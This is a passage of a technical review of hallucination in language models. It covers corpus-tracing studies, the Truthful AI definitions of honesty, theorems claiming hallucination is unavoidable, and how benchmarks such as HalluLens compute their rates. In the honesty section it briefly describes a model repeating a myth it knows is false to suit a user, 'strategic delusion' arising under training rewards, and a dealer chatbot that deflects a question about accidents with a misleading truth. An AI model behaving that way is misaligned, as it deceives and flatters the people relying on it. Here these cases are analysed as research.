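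| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Within each generation of Llama, the share rises with model size. Lin and colleagues' explanation would predict this, since a larger model's remaining errors should more often be imitations. The numbers are small, though, and the gap between the two Llama-3 models is due to three names.

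Some names in the table are not false, so they are not supported falsehoods. The researchers marked a package as invented if neither the official package index nor Python's documentation listed it. They flagged `rest_framework`, which programmers install from the index as `djangorestframework` but import in their code as `rest_framework`, so a model that imports it under that name is right. Ravichander and colleagues noticed such differences in naming when they read some of the matching documents. Other flagged names, such as `your_module` and `my_class`, look like placeholders for the user's own files, so using them hardly amounts to a claim that a public package exists.

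The test for each type also changed with the subject. For invented meetings between historical figures, the researchers examined 100 false answers from each of three models. They labeled an answer type B if both names appeared in a single document, and type A if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death in documents that named them. A reader could work out from such dates that Friedrich Nietzsche never met James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Type B was rare, and some of the answers labeled type B may have had no support in the corpus, because a document can name two people without saying that they met.

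The test was stricter for senators' universities. An error was type B only if the senator's name and the wrong university appeared together and a sample of ten documents supported the false claim. An error was type A if a Wikipedia article gave the right university, and type A errors were common among the Llama models. An overall split into the three types would mean little, because a document that counts as the source of an error in one task would not count in another.

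Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their search cannot establish causes. A model may produce a false name that occurs in its corpus without having learned the name there. Testing this would require removing the documents that contain the name, retraining the model and checking whether the error disappears. The search also looks for facts as the models worded them, so it misses facts that the corpus only implies. When models added material while simplifying a text, about 65 percent of the added terms that the researchers could check occurred in the training text, but this is weak evidence of a source because most terms occur somewhere in a collection that large.

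### What the corpus contains and what the model has learned

Type A errors show that a model can fail to produce a fact that its corpus contains. A model can also produce such a fact without having learned it. When Ravichander and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B whether 5023 is a prime number, it correctly said yes, but then gave the factorisation 5 × 10047. A large web corpus very probably includes a list of primes with 5023 in it, so the answer is a supported truth, but the absurd factorisation suggests that the model guessed. A supported claim can still be a guess, because support depends on what the corpus contains and not on how the model arrived at the claim.

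Two studies from 2026 test the model itself by checking whether an error recurs. In one, Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions, then repeated each question with different instructions, different settings for choosing tokens, and rewordings that contained no hints. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model had access to the fact. With ten rewordings, the models gave a right answer at least once for 62 percent of the questions they had first failed. For another 36 percent, they gave only wrong answers, with no sign of doubt. For the remaining 2 percent, they never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

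The first figure is strong evidence against equating a wrong answer with a gap in the corpus, but it probably overstates what the models had learned, because it counts a question as rescued after a single right answer. For half of the questions that rewording could rescue, Gemma answered correctly in at most about 17 percent of the versions, and Llama in at most about 13 percent. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses, which become more likely as more rewordings are tried. Adding versions can only move a question out of the persistent group, so Kim and colleagues treat the size of that group as an upper limit on the knowledge that rewording cannot reach.

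When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. A question counted as uncertain if the model expressed doubt in response to any version of it, so a user who asks only once would see less improvement than these numbers suggest.

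Kim and colleagues suggest that persistent errors arise because the fact is absent from the training data or the model learned it poorly. Models may also persist in an error because they learned a false answer well, which would explain why rewording the questions in TruthfulQA hardly changed the scores. An error that survives rewording may therefore have support in the training text or none at all, and nobody can tell which without checking the corpus.

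Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They drew five answers to each question, using settings that allowed variety, and kept the questions on which the answers agreed in meaning. Some of these consistent answers were right and others wrong, so detectors that look for disagreement had little basis for telling them apart. One such detector, semantic entropy, scored about 0.58 for Llama-2-7B on questions from the reading test SQuAD. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy did worse on the consistent answers than on the full test sets in four of six comparisons and better in the other two.

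Liew and colleagues' own detector adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and measures how much this changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the parameters. They expect a small change for facts the model learned from many different contexts, and a large one for errors it memorised from sparse or noisy text. The detector scored 0.74 on the same SQuAD questions, but on another question set with Llama-3-8B it beat the best rival by only about 0.01.

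If their explanation is right, the detector should miss the most common supported falsehoods. The brain myth appears in many contexts, so it should look like a well-learned fact. Liew and colleagues also warn that rare facts can look like memorised errors, so the detector might flag a true claim that occurs in only one document. The detector would then respond to how widely the corpus repeats a claim, which is closer to the corpus standard than to the factual one, even though its designers scored it on whether answers were correct.

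### Honesty and truthfulness

The difference between what a corpus contains and what a model has learned also matters for a comparison that the 2023 paper on invented titles makes in passing. It says that some people refer to the distinction between grounded and correct statements as "honesty" versus "truthfulness", and cites Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. Their definitions concern every statement $S$ that a system might make:

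$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)) \\
\text{Honest:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)) \\
\text{Undeluded:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))
\end{aligned}$$

Truthfulness matches correctness, but honesty matches groundedness only if a model believes exactly what its corpus supports. The comparison is tempting because honesty and groundedness lead to truthfulness by parallel arguments. A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. If we replace "the system believes $S$" with "the corpus supports $S$", the argument becomes that a model must be truthful if it makes only supported claims and its corpus supports only truths.

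That condition can fail in two ways. A model may have learned that the brain myth is false and still repeat it to a user who seems to expect it. The model is then dishonest, even though the corpus supports the claim. Another model may have confused two senators during training and consistently name the wrong university for one of them, including when it reasons about who studied together. No document backs the claim, so the model hallucinates under the corpus standard, but it is honest because by any reasonable test it believes what it says.

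Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to attribute beliefs to an AI system, but they expect a good method to predict what the system does when it acts competently and to match the computations behind its behaviour. Rewording a question is a crude test of whether an attributed belief predicts behaviour. An answer that disappears after a slight rewording is poor evidence of a belief, and one that survives thirty versions is better evidence. These experiments therefore test honesty more directly than groundedness, which an evaluator can settle only by examining the training text.

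Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems, partly because it does not require identifying a machine's beliefs. They also point out that a system rewarded in training for both honesty and a useful falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

Since no system can avoid every error, "Truthful AI" sets a practical target of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this from the information it had. This target keeps part of the corpus standard's concern for fairness without excusing every falsehood the corpus supports. Repeating the brain myth would be negligent, because corrections are easy to find in the same corpus. The answer about Tokyo is harder to judge, because the model had no record of the Paris Games taking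 place but could have said when its information ended.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) replies that strategic delusion is a problem only because this definition of honesty is too simple. It argues that honesty requires more than saying what one believes, and that a system can be truthful in Evans and colleagues' sense and still behave dishonestly. The car dealer's chatbot that answers a question about accidents by mentioning a passed inspection seems to be an example. The statement is true, the chatbot's records support it, and the chatbot presumably believes it, so neither hallucination standard counts it as an error, and the 2021 definition of honesty does not count it as dishonest.

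## What the theorems on unavoidable hallucination assume

People often cite a few theorems as proof that language models will always hallucinate. Each theorem relies on an exact definition of hallucination, but the definitions differ. The corpus standard and the factual standard disagree only about supported falsehoods and unsupported truths, so whether a result carries over from one to the other depends on how much of the model's output falls into those two categories. If a theorem shows that at least 10 percent of the output is false, then at least 10 percent is also unsupported, provided that the corpus supports none of the false output. Conversely, if at least 10 percent is unsupported, then nearly as much is false, provided that few of the unsupported claims are true.

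Most of these theorems assume a training corpus without errors. That makes the first step easy, but no large corpus is free of errors.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2023 and revised in 2024. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Inequalities such as 17 < 252395 are not arbitrary because a model can learn the rule behind them, so the theorem does not imply that a model will get them wrong.

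The proof assumes a source that produces documents at random. Each document contains at most one arbitrary claim, and all the claims are true. The training corpus consists of $n$ documents drawn independently from this source, and the model generates text without a prompt. A claim is a fact if the source has any chance of producing it, and every other plausible claim is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any claim in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

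This definition differs from the corpus standard because a true report of someone's lunch counts as a fact even if it is not in the training sample. It matches the factual standard only because Kalai and Vempala assume that the source contains all the facts and no errors.

The theorem is strongest for calibrated models. Here, a model is calibrated if, among the claims it generates with any given probability, say one in a million, the source produces each claim with that same probability on average. A model that generates every plausible claim equally often meets this condition, so calibration requires little knowledge. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1.

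*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) studies a different kind of calibration, that of ratings of how likely claims are to be true. If the ratings are perfectly calibrated and a system keeps only claims rated at least 90 percent likely, then a claim it keeps has at least a 90 percent chance of being true, though the system may keep very few. The paper warns that the two results use different definitions of calibration and of error and cannot be equated. Kalai and Vempala's title therefore does not mean that a system with well-calibrated confidence must state falsehoods.

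Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of generated texts that contain a falsehood. The other terms are:

- $m$, the once-seen share, is the number of facts that appear in exactly one training document, divided by $n$.
- Miscalibration is the number defined above.
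- $|F|$ is the number of facts and $|H|$ the number of plausible falsehoods of the same kind.
- $7/\sqrt{n}$ allows for sampling error in the once-seen share.

The once-seen share estimates how often the source produces a fact that is missing from the corpus. If we remove one document at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when no other document contains it, so the chance of this is the once-seen share. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing.

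If the source produces unseen facts 20 percent of the time, a calibrated model must generate unseen claims about 20 percent of the time. By assumption, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, so the model cannot pick out the true ones. Since falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, nearly all the unseen claims it generates are false. The third term allows for lucky guesses and some slack in the calibration condition. Its factor is as large as 300 because the bound must hold with 99 percent probability.

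Suppose the once-seen share is 20 percent, miscalibration is 0.02, there is one fact per million plausible falsehoods, and the corpus has a million documents. The bound is then

$$0.20 - 0.02 - 0.0003 - 0.007 = 0.1727,$$

so at least about 17 percent of the generated texts contain a falsehood. No much better bound is possible in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that recites memorised facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen claim at random, with a probability equal to the once-seen share. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

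The theorem does not explain invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in a large corpus, so the share that appears only once should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. They also write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. A model that outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, but it is poorly calibrated.

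### Why the bound fails for birthdays

Birthdays are a natural example of arbitrary facts, but there are only 364 wrong dates for each person, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound is negative and gives no information. Even if every birthday in the corpus appeared exactly once, the bound would be only about 15 percent.

Most of the loss comes from requiring 99 percent certainty. For a bound that holds with 50 percent probability, the factor of 300 falls to 6 and the third term to about 0.016. Birthdays also violate the assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, because learning one person's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for that person. Kalai and Vempala have a version that allows some unseen claims to be likelier than others, but it multiplies the third term by a factor that grows as the probabilities become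 more unequal.

### Generating text and recognising valid text

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues published a more general argument that relates generating text to classifying it. They divide plausible strings into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and assume that the training distribution $p$ produces only valid strings. They then consider the task of classifying strings as valid or erroneous, when half are drawn from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can be used as a classifier for this task by labeling a string valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

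Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of wrong answers on this test ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the threshold with the total that $p$ gives to them.

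The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of wrong answer:

- The model gives an error a probability above the threshold. This adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the test's error rate, but the model generates that string with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much.
- The model gives a valid string a probability below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the model's total probability below the threshold is still about right. Valid strings can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, so the rest must belong to errors.

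A model that gets 10 percent of the test wrong therefore generates errors at least 20 percent of the time, minus the two corrections. The inequality holds whatever the reason for the wrong answers, so it also covers models too weak for a task. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "out of" it cannot tell whether the sentence was about a woman who was out of her mind or a man who was out of his. If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

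Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pre-training, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss that training minimises. Post-training can break this calibration, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. They point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They argue separately that hallucinations survive post-training because tests reward guessing.

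A version with prompts covers birthdays. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" is also valid. Let $q$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; q - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays, $2/w$ is 2/364, or about 0.0055, compared with 0.82 in the 2024 bound. The correct answers are independent of one another, so good and bad luck average out over many people, and the proof needs much less allowance for a lucky model. However, the term for sample size is larger than before.

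| Term | Lunches, 2024 bound, 1 million documents | Birthdays, 2024 bound, 1 million documents | Birthdays, 2025 bound, 1 million examples | Birthdays, 2025 bound, 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once-seen share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Miscalibration | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ratio of truths to falsehoods | −0.0003 | −0.82 | −0.0055 | −0.0055 |
| Sample size | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.118 | −0.015 |
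| Lower bound on the error rate | 17% | None | 6% | 16% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. This is a fair approximation for a very large set of examples, but with a million examples the guaranteed rate is less than a third of that 20 percent.

### From false output to unsupported output

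Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods but say that their bound also applies to output not grounded in the training data, because "a generated factual error cannot be grounded in factually correct training data". This is correct for an error-free corpus if support means that the corpus states or entails a claim, since true statements never entail a false one. The bound then holds under both standards. The hallucination rate under the corpus standard is at least as high as under the factual one, since it also counts unsupported truths.

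The step is less secure if a text can support a claim just by making it probable. True documents saying that Ana was born in Lima would then support the claim that she speaks Spanish, even if she does not. Facts that change over time would cause a similar problem, but the theorems assume that facts do not change.

When the corpus contains errors, a false statement can still have support in it, even word for word, as with the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains. Suppose that at least 17 percent of a model's output is false, and that copied falsehoods make up 5 percent of the output. We can then conclude only that at least 12 percent is unsupported. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy training data to produce even higher error rates, which is plausible under the factual standard. But the additional errors may be copied from the corpus, and those would not be hallucinations under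 the corpus standard.

Their inequality can still yield a result for the corpus standard, because the mathematics does not require "valid" to mean true. An analyst could define the valid strings as everything the training distribution can produce, including myths. The assumption that training text is valid then holds automatically, and the inequality bounds the output outside this set. Such output cannot be in the corpus, so it is unsupported if support requires the corpus to state a claim. But the result then gives no information about truth. If a man's only obituary misprints his birthday, a model that guesses the correct date has made an error by this definition.

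Das and Srivastava study the relation between the two kinds of output directly, using Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If support requires the corpus to state a claim, this is exactly the hallucination rate under the corpus standard. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of statements missing from the corpus. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

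$$\text{false output} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{100K}{|U|}\right).$$

With one fact per million unseen statements, at least 99.99 percent of the unsupported output is false. With one per 364, the figure is about 73 percent. All false output is unsupported because the corpus contains no errors. The choice between the standards therefore hardly affects the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts when the corpus is error-free and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

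This result does not require calibration, so a model that keeps generating new statements cannot avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava also derive a lower bound from the share of facts missing from the corpus, as Kalai and Vempala did, but theirs divides that share by $K + 1$. With a million facts and a missing share of 20 percent, this lower bound on the hallucination rate is at most 0.00002 percent, so the bound in terms of innovation is much more useful.

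Both assumptions behind the close match can fail. A model that only recites a corpus full of myths has an innovation rate of zero but still states falsehoods. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can correctly state an inequality that nobody has written down, because such facts are not arbitrary. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether output is correct may let a model innovate with fewer hallucinations.

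Experiments on these bounds have used small models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training data in simulations and found that it drove hallucination as Kalai and Vempala predict. Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They had people and language models judge whether each generated text was a review, and the share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. This is some evidence that the relation holds even when the assumptions are not exactly met, but a text can pass as a review without being true or having support in the corpus.

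### A truth function that contradicts the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination without using probabilities. It represents the truth as a computable function $f$ that gives one correct output for every possible input. A function is computable if some program can calculate it. The training data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input. This is a version of the factual standard in which any computable function can serve as the truth.

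The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It starts with two lists, both numbered from 0. One contains all the models in some family, at every stage of training, and the other contains all possible questions. The proof then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

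Every model is wrong infinitely often if the correct answer to question $i$ is instead defined to differ from the answers of all models from 0 to $i$. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question. Applying the argument to a list of all the stages of a single model shows that for any computable model there is a truth function on which it hallucinates.

The proof starts with a list of models and then defines the truth to contradict each of them. This true function is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real world, hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world either. This follows only if the questions people actually ask include such a function, and the diagonal argument does not show that they do.

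They also give less artificial examples, such as listing every string of a given length. The list grows exponentially with the length, so any model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once the strings are long enough. Most people would blame such failures on a lack of computing time rather than call them hallucination.

Xu and colleagues give two further exceptions to the theorem. They say it does not apply to models that get information about the truth by other means, such as a search engine or a database, as many current chat systems do. They also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although "I don't know" would not match $f$ under their formal definition.

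The result also holds under the corpus standard, as the bound of Kalai and colleagues does, because the training pairs are all correct and so a false answer has no support. But the diagonal argument adds little under that standard for a model that must answer every question. A finite corpus contains answers to only finitely many questions, so almost every answer would count as unsupported, including the correct ones. A program that looks up answers in the corpus and otherwise abstains never hallucinates under the corpus standard, whatever the truth function is.

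Proving that hallucination is inevitable also does not show how often it happens. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many, but users meet an error less than once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that there is a single truth, not necessarily computable, on which every language model fails infinitely often. They then prove that the probability of failure can still be made arbitrarily small with enough training data.

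Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty string for all others. It works because almost all questions are below some length, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all of those. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the program would need more than $10^{28}$ examples. They show that no method does much better in the worst case, and they do not propose the program for practical use. They also assume that every training answer is acceptable. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it gives no reason to expect that errors will be rare in practice.

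### Generating new strings of an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the generator must output a string the adversary has not yet shown. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to the chosen language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one method succeeds for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

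For example, let the languages be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. After seeing 12 and 18, the generator can safely output 24 without knowing which language the adversary picked, because every language on the list that contains both 12 and 18 also contains 24. Generation can therefore be possible even when identifying the language is not. Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that identification is impossible for many lists.

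Validity here means membership in the language from which the examples come. If the language is the set of all true statements, an invalid output is a hallucination under the factual standard. Under the corpus standard, if support means that the corpus states a claim, every successful output is an unsupported truth, because successful outputs have to be new. If entailment counts as support, 24 is supported in the example above, provided the list of languages counts as background knowledge. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the errors eventually stop, and an output can be valid even when the examples so far do not settle whether it is.

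The first method avoids invalid strings by being cautious. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that it keeps narrowing its guesses and may end up generating only a tiny part of the language. In the example, if the language were the even numbers, the method could safely output multiples of 1,000 forever. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for many lists, a broad class of generators cannot both avoid invalid strings and cover every string in the language that has not yet appeared. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds this tension under every formal notion of breadth proposed by then.

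Covering the whole language is a strict requirement, however. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later result by Kleinberg and Wei that a generator can cover at least half of the language, measured by density, for every countable list. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the adversary's strings. These theorems therefore do not show that a model must hallucinate to be useful, since whether it must depends on how much of the language it has to cover.

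The original model also assumes that every example is valid. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) allows a finite number of invalid examples and shows that one form of the task, uniform generation, becomes strictly harder. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) allows infinitely many, but has to restrict the adversary, for example by limiting the share of invalid examples. In these versions the training text can contain falsehoods, but an output is still valid only if it belongs to the true language. If outputs must also be new, the generator is not allowed to copy a false example, so these versions leave out the most common kind of supported falsehood.

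Panigrahi and colleagues relax the requirement that errors eventually stop, and require only that the share of time steps with an error stays within some limit in the long run. This makes generation possible for some uncountable collections of languages where it was not before, even when the permitted share is zero. (Errors at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stop, but their share tends to zero.) For every share above zero, there is a collection that a generator can handle at that share but at no lower one. For some other collections, no generator can guarantee even one correct string.

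Panigrahi and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of steps, which can differ widely from the share of distinct strings that are false. Suppose that in every ten steps a generator produces a new correct string, repeats it eight times, and then produces a new false string. It hallucinates in 10 percent of steps, but half of its distinct strings are false. The researchers therefore also study generators that are not allowed to repeat a string, for which the two shares are equal.

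## Measuring hallucination under each standard

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions. The model abstains on 10 and answers 90, making a single claim in each answer. Of the 90 answers, 60 are true and supported by the training corpus, 12 are false but supported, 5 are true but unsupported, and 13 are false and unsupported. The hallucination rate among the 90 answers is 20 percent under the corpus standard, which counts the 18 unsupported answers, and 27.8 percent under the factual standard, which counts the 25 false ones.

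Both rates change if the evaluator divides by something other than the number of attempts. Published tests use at least three denominators.

| Hallucinations divided by | Corpus standard | Factual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 18/90 = 20% | 25/90 = 27.8% |
| All questions | 18/100 = 18% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Hallucinations plus abstentions | 18/28 = 64.3% | 25/35 = 71.4% |

Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that a user's question gets a wrong answer. The last denominator leaves out every good answer, so the rate shows how often the model answers instead of abstaining when it has no good answer. A model that never abstains therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 percent by that measure, even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right. In this example, the choice of denominator changes the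 rate by up to 46 points, and the choice of standard changes it by 7 or 8.

The hallucination rate for long answers also depends on whether it counts statements or whole responses. Bang and colleagues describe a test, HaluEval 2.0, that reports both the share of hallucinated statements within responses and the share of responses with at least one. If every response makes ten claims and gets exactly one wrong, the first rate is 10 percent and the second is 100 percent.

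### HalluLens

HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure hallucination against the training corpus. They ran its three new tasks on 13 models that are now about two years old.

PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions. The software sorts 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten groups by importance and draws 500 pages from each group. The researchers use importance as a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training data. A language model then uses one section of each page to write a question and a reference answer of no more than ten words. In a sample that the researchers checked, 97.2 percent of the reference answers were correct. The questions are new each time, so developers cannot train on them in advance. Another language model judges whether the tested model abstained and, if not, whether its answer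 was correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations.

LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for answers of at least a paragraph. Its software splits each response into claims and checks each claim against the five most similar passages it finds in Wikipedia. Earlier tests of long answers used web search at this step. Bang and colleagues deliberately left it out because a search returns up-to-date facts that the training corpus may not contain.

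The prompts in NonExistentRefusal are about things that do not exist. Some are species or medicines whose names mix parts of real names, and others are invented businesses, events and products. A model fails if it responds as if the thing were real.

| Model | Abstained (PreciseWikiQA) | Wrong, of attempts (PreciseWikiQA) | Correct, of all questions (PreciseWikiQA) | Claims supported (LongWiki) | Treated as real (NonExistentRefusal) |
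|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

On the short questions, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate of all 13 models, and GPT-4o had the most correct answers. But Llama abstained on more than half of the questions. GPT-4o answered 43 percent of all questions wrongly, and Llama 12 percent. Wrong answers made up 91 percent of GPT-4o's combined wrong answers and abstentions, and 17 percent of Llama's. In long answers, where both models seldom abstained, a larger share of GPT-4o's claims were supported than of Llama's.

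A model can also abstain for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they never treated an invented medicine as real.

Bang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent in December 2024 on a summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The reference there is the article the model has to summarise. Someone could therefore have truthfully given GPT-4o's hallucination rate as either 1.5 percent or 45 percent.

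### Whether HalluLens measures the corpus standard

PreciseWikiQA is meant to apply the corpus standard, but its judge compares each answer only with a reference answer from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had the right answer to all 100 questions in the worked example, the judge would mark the 12 supported falsehoods as incorrect, because it is not given the other documents in the corpus that support them. It would mark the 5 unsupported truths as correct, because they match Wikipedia. The test would report 27.8 percent, the rate under the factual standard. The rate would be 20 percent under Bang and colleagues' own definition, which accepts support from any part of the training data.

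The test departs from the factual standard when Wikipedia is wrong or out of date, because an answer that repeats Wikipedia's mistake passes. Unlike most factual tests, it also counts every abstention as a "false refusal", a failure to produce something the model should have learned, because Bang and colleagues assume that the answer was in the training corpus. The corpus standard affects which questions they ask and how they interpret abstentions, but they still label an answer "incorrect" when it disagrees with Wikipedia.

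LongWiki is harder to classify. It counts a true claim that the model learned from a local newspaper as unsupported if the selected passages do not mention it, although the claim is not a hallucination under either standard. LongWiki therefore probably overstates the hallucination rate of models that draw on sources other than Wikipedia.

NonExistentRefusal cannot distinguish between the two standards, because a detailed description of a made-up printer is both false and unsupported by the training text. So none of the three tasks is designed to score claims that count as hallucinations under only one standard.

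### Tests of factual recall

OpenAI researchers released SimpleQA in 2024. It is a set of short questions that each have one settled answer. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then calculate correct answers as a share of all questions and as a share of attempted questions. Bang and colleagues note that subtracting the second figure from 100 percent gives a hallucination rate comparable to theirs. About 80 percent of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia, and models rank similarly on SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA. This is further evidence that PreciseWikiQA measures much the same thing as a factual test.

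Bang and colleagues would accept SimpleQA, read in this way, as a substitute for a hallucination test. They reject FreshQA and RealTimeQA, whose answer keys follow current events, because a model fails them when the world has changed since its training. Someone who uses the factual standard would want such questions for that reason. In practice, the two kinds of test therefore differ mostly in whether the answer key has a fixed date.

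PopQA, another test of recall, uses questions about obscure subjects. It does not record whether a model declined to answer, so a low score could come from wrong answers or refusals.

Anthropic uses a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied this score to three sets of questions without giving the model web search or other tools. The sets included SimpleQA Verified, a successor to SimpleQA, and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1 percent correctly and was unsure about 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent incorrect and a net score of about 33. Its hallucination rate, the share of attempted questions it answered incorrectly, was 31 percent.

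### Scores in late 2026

The most current public comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It uses the factual standard, because it marks answers right or wrong regardless of any model's training data. It reports accuracy, a net score from −100 to 100, and a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions.

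Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on accuracy with 79 percent and on net score with 67. These figures imply that about 12 percent of its responses were wrong and the other 9 percent were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate by the firm's formula is therefore about 12/21, or 57 percent. The same wrong answers would be about 13 percent of attempts if the remaining 9 percent were all abstentions.

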